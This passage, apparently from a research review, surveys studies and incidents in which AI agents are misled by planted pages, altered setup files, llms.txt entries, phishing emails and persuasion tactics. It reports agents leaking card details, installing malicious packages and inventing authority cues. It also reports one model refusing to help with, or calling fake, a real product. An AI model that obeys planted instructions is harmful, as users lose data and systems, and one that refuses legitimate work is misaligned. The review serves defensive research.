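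Whether the model should have been more convinced by three pages depends on whether they were independent. Suppose that an unfamiliar product has odds of 1 to 9 of being good, which is a 10% chance. Suppose also that a favourable page from an honest source triples those odds. One page gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. With three independent sources, the odds triple three times:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

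Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. If one author wrote all three pages, the chance stays at 25%, because an author who praised the product once would do so again, and the second and third pages add no evidence. If that author is the seller, who would have praised the product however bad it was, the first page adds no evidence either, and the chance stays at 10%.

An agent usually can't be sure who wrote the pages, but even a slight suspicion should count for a lot. Suppose that an honest source praises 60% of good products and 20% of bad ones, which gives the same ratio of three. Three independent sources all praise a good product with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and a bad one with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If there is a 10% chance that a single author wrote all three pages, the agreement multiplies the odds by

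(0.9 × 0.216 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 9.4

The product then has about a 51% chance of being good, instead of 75%. If there is a 50% chance that a single author wrote all three pages, the product's chance of being good falls to 30%. Independent sources rarely all praise a bad product, so when a bad product gets three favourable pages, a single author is the more likely explanation.

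Gemini 3 Flash's results look more like those of a reader who never considers this possibility, but they don't measure the model's confidence. They also don't show what made the extra pages persuasive, because each new page had a different apparent source, different text and possibly different arguments. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers repeated a forged-authority page instead of one of the consensus pages.

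Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested whether the number of publishers matters when the number of reports stays the same. Agents saw three reports, from either one publisher or several, that all relied on the same unsupported claim. They wrongly treated the claim as verified 75.0% of the time with one publisher and 78.3% with several, a difference too small to establish an effect. Models may respond more to different texts than to different publisher names, but these agents used Qwen3-4B, a very small model that made the mistake so often with one publisher that there was little room for an increase.

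### A resistant model can fail a different test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model in SearchGEO and Gemini 3 Flash the least safe, but Luo and Chen found nearly the opposite. They collected ten real search results for each of 225 products, then replaced the main brand in the top three results with an invented one. They left the web addresses and the rest of the text unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand 49.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so 13.3% of the time, the lowest rate among 12 models, and the highest rate was 73.8%.

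Claude's result probably depends on how the pages were made. It had resisted the SearchGEO attacks partly by noticing signs of coordination, and a genuine page with one name changed has few such signs. When Luo and Chen replaced the whole text with a fake review, they fooled 11 of the 12 models more often than they had by changing the brand. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's ability to spot fabricated pages may therefore offer little protection when someone plants a claim in a real page, for example in a forum comment.

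The models also couldn't search again for other evidence. This may matter, because Bi and colleagues found that two models endorsed fake brands less often when they could search and open pages themselves than when they received the top pages all at once. None of this explains why Gemini 3 Flash did so well. The success rate of a single attack evidently doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle other attacks.

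Position mattered more in this test than in SearchGEO. In a further experiment on electronics and appliances, one altered page at the top of the results fooled the two most vulnerable open-weight models 27% of the time. In any lower position, the same page fooled the open-weight models 1% to 4% of the time. SearchGEO moved three agreeing pages together, and an agent may notice agreement anywhere in the list but overlook a single page lower down. The studies also used different models, which could also explain the difference.

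Prior knowledge seems to have protected the models. They recommended invented restaurants and other dining options 82% of the time, but invented phones and computers only 23%. The attack generally worked less well in categories where models already agreed, without search results, on which real brands to recommend. A coding agent searching for an obscure error is closer to the restaurant case.

Fooled models also made up authority cues. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both recommended an invented brand of screen protector and described it as popular or well regarded, although the altered pages contained no such claims. Across the study, phrases suggesting popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others. A user who sees only the answer could therefore think a product has a good reputation when there is no such claim even in the attacker's pages.

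### Why searching again may not help

In most tests, agents don't keep searching until they find evidence against a planted page, though they can. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested two open-weight OpenAI models on difficult questions that usually take several searches to answer. With a false document in the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. They also searched less and reported more confidence than without it. They often looked for support for the false claim, found none, and gave the answer anyway.

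Salesforce then mixed the false documents into a collection of more than 100,000 genuine ones and had the agents search it. The larger model gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time. If it still gave that answer about 80% of the time when it saw the false document, its searches must have found the document for roughly 29% of the questions. As in the Reddit experiment, the agent often avoided the attacker's answer because it didn't see the planted text.

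These agents gave few correct answers for an attack to change, since the larger model answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly without one. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used questions that their best model could usually answer. They built artificial websites about invented events and added one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 65.1% correct to 18.2%, although it could still search thousands of other articles. It made about 6.5 searches and page requests per question with or without the false article. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

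The planted pages in both studies sounded authoritative, but they also answered more of the question than most true pages did. Salesforce's false document met every condition in the question, while the true answer usually had to be pieced together from several pages. In *Synthetic Web*, each true article also contained only part of the answer. The agents may have accepted the false page because it let them stop searching, regardless of who appeared to have written it. A forum answer that claims to fix the exact error an agent has encountered has the same appeal.

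An agent that does look for confirmation may find more of the attacker's pages. For *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) invented products and wrote pages about them styled as official sites, reviews, expert articles, news stories, forum threads and social media posts. With one official-looking page, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recommended the invented product for 35.9% of 64 questions. Six pages written separately raised this to 39.1%, and six coordinated pages that the agent could reach from a linked buying guide raised it to 67.2%.

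The agents sometimes followed links from one planted page to another. They also searched for the product by name, and the test showed them only the attacker's pages, because no one else had written about a product that didn't exist. This favours the attacker, but it is realistic for a new name, because a developer or agent who searches for an unfamiliar package may find little except its author's pages. The researchers ran each test only once, on fairly few questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

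### How much do the trimmings add?

Bi and colleagues measured most directly how much apparent credibility adds to a false claim's influence, and they tested newer models than the other studies did. They kept the claim and the number of planted pages the same but presented the claim in three increasingly elaborate ways. The first was a bare assertion, typically in a personal or forum post. The second placed the claim in a natural context such as a buying guide. The third added apparent evidence, including ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The table shows how often agents that saw the claim endorsed the fake brand. The averages are calculated from the published rates for all ten models.

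| Model | Bare claim | Natural context | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| Average of ten models | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

The bare claim succeeded 43% of the time on average, and adding apparent evidence raised that by about eight percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. The increase was 22 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but for Kimi-K3 and one other model, the elaborate pages succeeded slightly less often than the bare claim. Most of the attack's success therefore came from getting an agent to read a relevant claim, though credibility cues made a further difference for some models.

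Agents given ordinary instructions rarely checked the claim about the fake brand. In about 2% of the cases where they had seen it, they looked for independent evidence and opened a new page that the attacker hadn't written.

In this study, turning on reasoning reduced endorsements by 10 points in Kimi-K3 and 16 in Qwen3.8-27B. Luo and Chen found the reverse in two smaller models, where reasoning increased the fooled rate by 9 and 18 points. Their models had a fixed set of pages, so they could use extra reasoning only to interpret the altered text, whereas the agents in the later study could use it to plan another search.

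The high rates for the newest models don't necessarily mean they are easier to fool than the models in SearchGEO. Bi and colleagues counted an answer as an endorsement even if it only called the fake brand "worth considering", and they planted some of the claims in real pages. Still, after Claude Opus 4.8 read the most elaborate pages, about half of its answers endorsed a brand that didn't exist.

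## When does an agent act on the advice it finds?

An agent that names a fake product in a report leaves the decision to the user, but one with a browser or a command line can act on the advice itself. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the user's request and the software around the model affect whether it does so at least as much as how credible the source looks.

### From a Reddit post to a malicious site

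Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, gave an early demonstration in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They mainly tested Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that could browse the web and run programs. They built a website for a fictional refrigerator and wrote Reddit posts with instructions for the agent to continue the user's task on that site. The site had a form for credit card details, which the researchers had given the agent in advance.

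In all ten trials that started from the Reddit post, the agent gave away the card number and address. When the researchers gave it the link to the malicious site directly, the attack failed all ten times. They concluded that the attack depends on agents' trust in established platforms.

But the two conditions differed in more than platform, because the Reddit post contained an instruction as well as a link. The plainest posts, which had no images and little justification, worked best, so the instruction may have mattered more than Reddit's name. Putting the same post on an unknown site would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the platform.

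Other attacks in the study were just as successful. After reaching the researchers' posts, the agent downloaded and ran an unknown program from a deliberately suspicious site in all ten trials of one attack, and sent phishing emails from the user's account in all ten of another. These rates apply only once an agent has found the post. The researchers didn't measure how often an agent would find such a post by itself, and they chose an obscure product so that real users wouldn't come across it.

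Blunt orders seem to work much less often on newer models. Hidden orders almost never worked in the product tests by Chen and colleagues, but those tests don't show what a current browsing agent would do with a credit card form. Attackers may not need orders, because agents also follow instructions that look like a normal part of the job.

### Altered setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf asked coding agents to read the files of a newly downloaded project, install the packages it needed and check that its main module loaded. The request didn't mention security. They tested nine pairs of model and harness: three Claude models in Claude Code, two of those models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, and Cursor with its automatic choice of model.

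Each of the twelve test scenarios contained a different trap in an otherwise plausible project. Some had a misspelled package name, and others pointed the installer to an unfamiliar package server or specified a version with a known security flaw. In one, the bad advice was in an error message. The table shows how often six of the pairs caught the problem before installing anything.

| Change to the project | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Copilot, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Cursor |
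|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 30/30 | 30/30 | 19/30 | 25/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Unknown server, local address | 10/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Unknown server, internet address | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
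| Install advice in an error message | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Across all nine pairs, agents caught 99% of the obvious misspellings, but only 19% of the unknown servers with a local address and 33% of those with an internet address. The researchers suggest that models have learned about misspelled packages from security advisories, whereas naming an extra package server is routine. The setting for doing so appears in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, the introductory documents that come with most projects. An agent that refused every such instruction would fail on many legitimate projects.

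More evidence of a problem didn't reliably help agents catch it. When a project listed 377 misspelled packages, three of the nine pairs caught the problem in every run and three missed it in every run.

Agents often warned developers too late. In the four main tests of package names, they installed the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs and pointed out the problem afterwards in 68 of those. By then, any malicious code could already have run. A late warning is more useful when a version has a known flaw, because the developer may be able to replace it before anyone exploits the flaw. Opus 4.8 gave such warnings in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, while the other seven pairs of model and tool gave none.

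### The same model in different software

Changing only the harness could reverse the result. Opus 4.8 caught the local package server in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 runs with the same project in Copilot. Sonnet 4.6 missed the internet server every time in Claude Code and caught it every time in Copilot.

In the runs where Opus refused the local server, it downloaded the package without installing it, opened it, and found code that collected passwords and keys. When Sonnet failed the same test, it trusted the README, installed the package without looking inside, and reported that setup was complete.

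Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's result to Claude Code's pause before running a command, and Sonnet's to Copilot's security-minded standing instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but swapping the harness changes the pause, the instructions and the tools at once, so their effects can't be separated. The pause can't be sufficient by itself, since Sonnet had the same one in Claude Code and still installed the package from the internet server. Whatever the cause, a model's safety score in one product doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

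### Why documents succeed where open requests fail

Safety training teaches models to refuse openly malicious requests, but a harmful instruction in a setup document doesn't reveal its purpose, and it appears among steps the user has just asked the agent to carry out. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against coding agents with strong defences. The same harmful code succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when it was hidden in documentation that the agent reused.

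Agents can also follow instructions in documents to do things that have little to do with installation. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added instructions to README files that led a commercial agent to send private files to an outsider. The attack succeeded in up to 85% of runs, and the instruction's position in the file made little difference. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the problem.

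The error-message test seems to show that agents consider where advice comes from. All nine pairs refused to install the suggested package, although many followed bad instructions in project files. The researchers conclude that agents are suspicious of instructions in a program's output but not of those in files that look trustworthy.

However, the error message differed from the project files in other ways. It recommended a package that wasn't on the project's own list, and it reported a module as missing that the project already contained. In many of the Codex runs, the project's module loaded first and the error never appeared, so some of those runs counted as successes without testing the agent's judgement. A fairer comparison would put the same recommendation in the error message and the README.

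An answer on Stack Overflow falls between the two. It may recommend a package that the project doesn't list, which should make an agent suspicious, but the agent searched for help because the listed packages weren't enough. These experiments altered files inside a project rather than search results, so they don't show how an agent would treat such an answer.

### What the user asks for

Users can change the risk of an attack without knowing that the risk exists. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in copies of 20 real software projects and varied the user's request. In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, they counted an attack as successful if the agent's actions caused a secret to be sent to a test server.

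| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The attack succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. In both cases the malicious code was in a test file, or in a script that the test file started. The simplest explanation is that running the tests is likely to execute that file, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests or none. The lower rate for bug fixes therefore doesn't show that the agent was more careful.

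Whether the agent read the altered file explains less of the difference between running tests and installing the project. Among runs in which the agent had read it, the attack succeeded in 51% of testing runs and 26% of installation runs. The agent raised an alarm in 11% of the testing runs and 36% of the installation runs. The researchers think that agents treat setup files as something to check and test files as something to run. But the files also differed, so the malicious code may have been easier to spot in a setup file.

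The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. Zhu and colleagues collected real prompts from social media, sorted them into 15 styles and rewrote the tasks in three of them. Very short, vague requests reduced the success rate from about 24% to 19%. Requests with typos raised it to 26%, which could easily be chance. The overall effect of style was barely significant (p = 0.048) and may be exaggerated, because the researchers picked these three styles after they stood out in a trial run on part of the same benchmark.

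The paper gives two conflicting reasons for the lower risk with short requests. Either the agent explored the project more thoroughly and found the malicious code, or it did less work and never reached the code. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because the agent didn't give more warnings after short requests. In the paper's example, it took 37 actions and ran two test commands after the short request, compared with 52 actions and six test commands after the full one.

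### Doubting a notice and acting on it anyway

A model can rate a message as untrustworthy and still follow it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Belief* with 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine counterpart. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to act on the notice, and the model could use simulated tools to submit a form, make a payment, send a message or add a calendar event.

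Models often acted on notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash did so 27% of the time, and the four open-weight models 63% to 99% of the time. Still, four of the five models were more likely overall to act on notices they rated higher.

How often models acted on a false notice depended heavily on its type. Of the false notices, 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule, location or procedure, and 79 asked for payments or login details. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often models acted on each type. The last two columns combine both types with real scams and false claims, and compare users who request the action with users who forward the details and let the model decide.

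| Model | Logistics | Payments and login details | User requests the action | User lets the model decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 48% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 65% | 87% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98% | 34% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

The highest rates, 93% to 99%, cover only logistics notices and the four open-weight models. They include both notices the models trusted and notices they didn't. The models' ratings didn't predict which of these notices they acted on. That isn't surprising, because they acted on nearly all of them, which left almost no variation to predict.

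Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Suppose that acting on a genuine notice gains the user *b*, acting on a false one costs *c*, and the notice has a probability *p* of being genuine. Acting pays off on average if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If adding a wrong calendar entry does as much harm as adding a right one does good, the model should act when the notice is more likely than not to be genuine. If paying a false request does 99 times as much harm as paying a genuine one does good, the model should be more than 99% sure. The same credibility rating can therefore justify adding an event but not sending money. A model also can't check an invented schedule change, and the user has asked for the action, so it might sensibly comply and add a warning. The researchers would have counted that the same way as acting without a warning.

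Four of the five models were more cautious about payments and login details, which suggests that visible risk in an action restrains them more than doubt about the message. But the two groups of notices also differed in subject, and the payment notices looked more like familiar scams. To test the role of appearance, Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to the notices and real attacks without changing the requested actions. The average rating fell by almost a full point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Models still acted on 65% of the altered messages they had rated 1 or 2.

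Changing the user's request had a much larger effect. When the user left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54% of their original level. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less willing to act in general rather than better at spotting false messages.

The open-weight models are small and mostly old, so their results may overstate the problem for current agents. But the results may also understate it, because asking for a rating first made most models less likely to act, and ordinary users don't do that. The setup also differs from web research because the user had already chosen an action based on the notice. A coding agent that searches for a fix has to choose the action itself, so its doubts could have more influence on what it does.

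### Refusing the real product along with the fake

An agent can avoid every fake by refusing to recommend anything, a problem Chen and colleagues ran into when they tested add-on skills for OpenClaw. They used ten high-stakes tasks and planted three sources that recommended the same invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill and gave the exact install command in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten.

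Given the same questions with clean search results, Claude dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, although OpenClaw is real. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. Claude's refusals under attack therefore don't show that it could tell an invented skill from a genuine one.

Claude's refusals depended partly on the stakes. The researchers rewrote four of the tasks so that the skill only had to read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped dismissing OpenClaw on these tasks, but still gave no useful answer on three of the four. It also didn't wrongly reject the genuine product in three clean tests of another agent framework, Hermes Agent, or in eight clean tests of ordinary developer tools. Its distrust seems to have been specific to OpenClaw,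 perhaps because Claude knew little about that product.

GPT-5.4-mini's failure was more general. It also accepted 11 of 12 invented skills for Hermes Agent and Anthropic's own skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted ten. Yet in the setup experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had caught all 30 obvious misspellings and all 30 plausible alternative spellings, perhaps because it already knew the real packages' names. (The skills test counted install commands in the model's answer and didn't check whether an agent would run them.)

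### Incidents outside the laboratory

In 2026, agents inside real companies installed packages that a researcher had planted. The case involved llms.txt files, which websites publish to help language models find and use their content. On a software company's site, the file often includes installation instructions. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, about two thirds of which came from a plugin.

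Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, describes how the researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Files on 120 of them named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and the logs pointed to Claude, Codex and Hermes.

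Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* credits the work to a group called Pandex, gives slightly different counts, and says the first response took four minutes. It also reports that the researchers found one name already used to distribute real malware.

The instructions in this case were on the companies' own websites, so nobody had to forge an authority cue. An agent that checked the source would have found that it was genuine and probably reputable. It needed instead to check who owned the package. The same problem could affect a Stack Overflow answer that was correct when it was posted but names a package that has since disappeared.

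The public accounts don't include the number of agents that read the instructions and declined to install anything, so the success rate is unknown. They also don't show whether an employee approved each command, or whether the agent found the package's name in the llms.txt file or elsewhere in the company's documentation. Unlike the laboratory studies, though, the case shows installations on real corporate networks.

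A second incident was an attempted attack that failed. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. The incident is closer to prompt injection than to bad web advice, because coding agents read such files as instructions.

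Data from everyday software development suggest a smaller but more routine problem. Singla and colleagues, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, examined 117,062 changes to the packages that software projects use. Agents chose versions with known security flaws in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. The figures don't show where the agents got those version numbers, and people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves.

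### Why agents go ahead

Agents act on advice partly because they are trying to finish the task. The best evidence is that harmful actions dropped when users stopped asking for a specific action. Trying to finish the task can also affect how an agent reads a file. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent given a clearly worded request noticed malicious code in a build file and removed it. After a request full of typos, it took the same file as a sign that Java was missing, installed Java and continued with the build. None of these studies varied how urgent the task was or how often the agent had already failed, so they don't show whether an agent stuck on an error becomes more willing to try doubtful advice.

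Permissions granted in advance make mistakes more serious. In the setup experiment, Copilot, Codex and Cursor all ran with settings that let them execute commands without asking. The agents in the study of user requests could do everything without approval, and the 2025 browsing agent already had the user's card details and email login. Broad permissions explain why bad advice could cause immediate harm, but not why the agents believed or followed it. Testing the same harness with and without approval would show how much the permissions matter, provided the person approving the commands could recognise a bad one.

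The clearest gap is that none of the four harnesses Bagmar and Saraf tested automatically checked, before installing a package, whether it existed, whether its source was trustworthy or whether the version had known flaws. The models could often do some of these checks themselves. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified the problem in all ten when the user casually asked for a security review.

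An agent may not pass on a security warning even when another program supplies one. The researchers had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 install 20 packages with known flaws using Python's standard installer, which gives no security warnings, and neither model mentioned any of the flaws. They repeated the test with 20 flawed JavaScript packages and npm, which prints a security report after it has installed the packages. Opus passed on the warning all 20 times, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

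## Do agents fall for the same persuasion as people?

Many attacks on agents use tricks that first worked on people, such as posing as an official or inventing satisfied customers. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving away information, money or access. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the telecoms company Verizon in which social engineering was the second most common pattern in data breaches, at 17%.

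Language models respond to many of the same persuasion tricks as people. However, few experiments have given people and agents the same test, and their results conflict on whether agents are easier to fool.

### Seven principles of persuasion

Most researchers who study how agents respond to persuasion borrow from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who set out six principles in 1984 and later added a seventh. Two of them, authority and social proof, cover most of the cues on web pages.

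The authority principle is that people tend to go along with experts and officials. A title or a uniform alone is often enough, which is why impostors use them. On a web page, the equivalents include a famous publisher's name, an academic title and a claim that someone has verified the advice.

Social proof works when people aren't sure what to do and look at what others like them are doing. Vote counts, testimonials and synthetic consensus suggest that many others have already decided. An accepted-answer tick relies partly on social proof and partly on authority, because it records one ordinary user's verdict but looks like an official mark.

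People also try to act consistently with earlier commitments, so agreeing to a small request can make a larger one harder to refuse. The other four principles are that people return favours (reciprocity), go along with those they like, want things that seem scarce, and favour members of their own group (unity).

These principles can change what people do, but their effects depend on the setting. *Applying persuasive messages to reduce public outdoor smoking* lists healthy eating, environmental behaviour and hygiene among the areas where the principles have worked. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older shoppers. *Can I Influence You?* cites a study in which people rated authority messages as the most persuasive, followed by appeals to commitment, but people don't always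 act on messages they find persuasive. Developers sometimes rely on votes and accepted answers, although experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

### Getting a model to break its rules

Cialdini also co-authored a large experimental study of language models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three reasoning models for help making regulated drugs and chemicals, requests the models should refuse. For each principle of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. In the authority test, for example, the request came from a famous scientist in one prompt and from a stranger in the other. The researchers ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

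| Principle | Compliance with control prompt | Compliance with persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every principle raised it in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the results depend heavily on how a prompt applies them. Even among the control prompts, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced.

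In the commitment test, the model first answered an easier request, and its answer stayed in the conversation as an example of compliance. Commitment may have had a large effect because the model continued that pattern, which is a simpler explanation than a wish to be consistent.

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman". They suggest that models learn it from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and from later training that rewards polite, helpful answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it or include human participants for comparison. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the tactic being used, and in one case it described the user as trying to "butter me up".

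In this experiment, users tried to persuade the model to break a rule. An agent that reads a recommendation on a forum is not being persuaded by its user and usually has no rule against following the recommendation, so the effects may differ in size.

### Forged identities on web pages

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on web pages with an attack they call AgentBait. They built 500 tasks around everyday activities such as shopping, completing surveys and applying for jobs. Each page combined a persuasive message with a harmful request, such as downloading an unverified file or entering a bank card number. Five web-agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, did what the attacker wanted 67.5% of the time on average.

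Messages impersonating a trusted sender, such as a bank or a colleague, succeeded 75.8% of the time on average and 85% on the Agent-E framework. Claims that many other users had already complied succeeded 65.2% of the time, and urgent messages 62.6%.

These rates don't show how much the persuasion added, because an agent might have complied with a plain request. To find out, Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages with forged identities. The success rate fell by 14.3% on average, so the words helped, but most of the attacks would have worked without them.

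The researchers also tried different wordings on a task in which the user asked the agent to register for a course and the form ended with a harmful extra step. With no persuasive text, the attack succeeded 55% of the time. A line presenting the step as part of registering for that course raised the rate to 78%, while a line that named a different course lowered it to 48%. (The rates for each framework are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests only 12 runs per wording, so the drop to 48% may be chance.)

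Attacks succeeded almost as often when the agent's instructions included information that contradicted the attacker's message, such as a bank's real web address. When the attacker's request seemed to fit the user's task, the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time with such a contradiction and 75.2% without one. When the request conflicted with the task, the rates were 53.4% and 55.4%. Whether a request fitted the task evidently affected agents more than whether the story behind it was true.

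*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares all seven persuasion principles on six models, most of them newer than GPT-4o. Each attack was text planted in a copy of a site such as Gmail or LinkedIn, and it succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. The attacks worked 25% of the time on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

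In the experiment by Korgul and colleagues, social proof accounted for 18.1% of the 948 successful attacks, consistency for 17.9% and authority for 13.7%. Each principle appeared in 540 of the 3,780 runs, so social proof's 172 successes give it a success rate of about 32%. Consistency had almost the same rate, authority's was 24%, and unity's was the lowest at 18%. Unity had produced one of the largest increases in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, so the two studies differ on which principles work best.

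TRAP also can't show how much any principle added, because it didn't test any attacks without persuasion. Every attack also included a technique designed specifically to manipulate language models. The page's design had a larger effect than the choice of principle. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the time when the attacks used a button and 9% when the same attacks used a link.

### Requests that pose as the next step

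In the AgentBait experiment, the most successful kind of message presented the harmful request as another step in the task rather than appealing to authority. It worked 76.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the next most successful kind. A later study of email agents suggests that this approach can also work where open appeals to authority fail.

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether agents that manage an inbox could recognise phishing emails, which impersonate someone to steal information or access. All six agents in the main experiment caught every phishing email from public collections, many of which date from the 2000s. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and repeatedly revise its own writing instructions to exploit each agent's weaknesses. They excluded blatant orders to the agent, such as to ignore its instructions.

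The researchers analysed 180 of the resulting tests. In 51, the agent failed to treat the phishing email as suspicious, and in 21 it complied, for example by drafting a reply that gave away information. So in at least 30 of the 51 missed cases, the agent did not do what the attacker wanted.

Tan and colleagues correlated persuasion principles with agents' failures, using a measure for yes-or-no features that runs from −1 to 1. Emails that posed as the continuation of existing work or appealed to an earlier commitment were associated with more missed detections (0.24) and somewhat more compliance (0.14). Authority and urgency were associated with fewer missed detections (−0.15 and −0.20). All of these correlations are weak, and the one for compliance would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all 180 tests were independent.

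Tan and colleagues describe these results as associations and don't claim that any principle caused the failures. The emails were tailored to different agents, and some agents were much easier to fool than others. If the emails for an easily fooled agent happened to mention ongoing work more often, that framing would be associated with failure even if it had no effect. The principles also overlapped. One published example that an agent complied with combined an appeal to earlier discussions, a professional job title and a friendly tone.

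A small follow-up gives better evidence that the framing matters. The researchers changed the writing instructions and tested the new emails on two agents. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the original emails, 58% when the instructions left out commitment and consistency, and 100% when they used authority and urgency instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67%, 92% and 100%. The percentages suggest that each version had about 12 emails. The changes may also have made the emails less convincing in other ways.

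It isn't clear why authority words helped the attacker on web pages but not in emails. One possible reason is that the email study used newer models. The type of message may also matter. An urgent email from an official is a textbook example of phishing, so the models' training data probably includes many warnings about it, while a verification box on a page that the user asked the agent to visit looks more routine. Testing the same model and the same authority claim in both settings would help separate these explanations.

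*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) changed one cue at a time. An agent first agreed to help another agent prepare and check a document. The other agent then asked it to release the document, although the user hadn't approved the release. In half of the tests, the other agent also cited the earlier agreement. This raised how often the first agent tried to release the document from 43.3% to 96.7%, although the agreement and the user's permissions were the same in both versions.

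Adding a claim of authority made no difference, but this part of the experiment couldn't have detected much of an effect, because with or without the claim the agents never failed on one measure and always failed on the other. Boots again tested only Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on two invented tasks.

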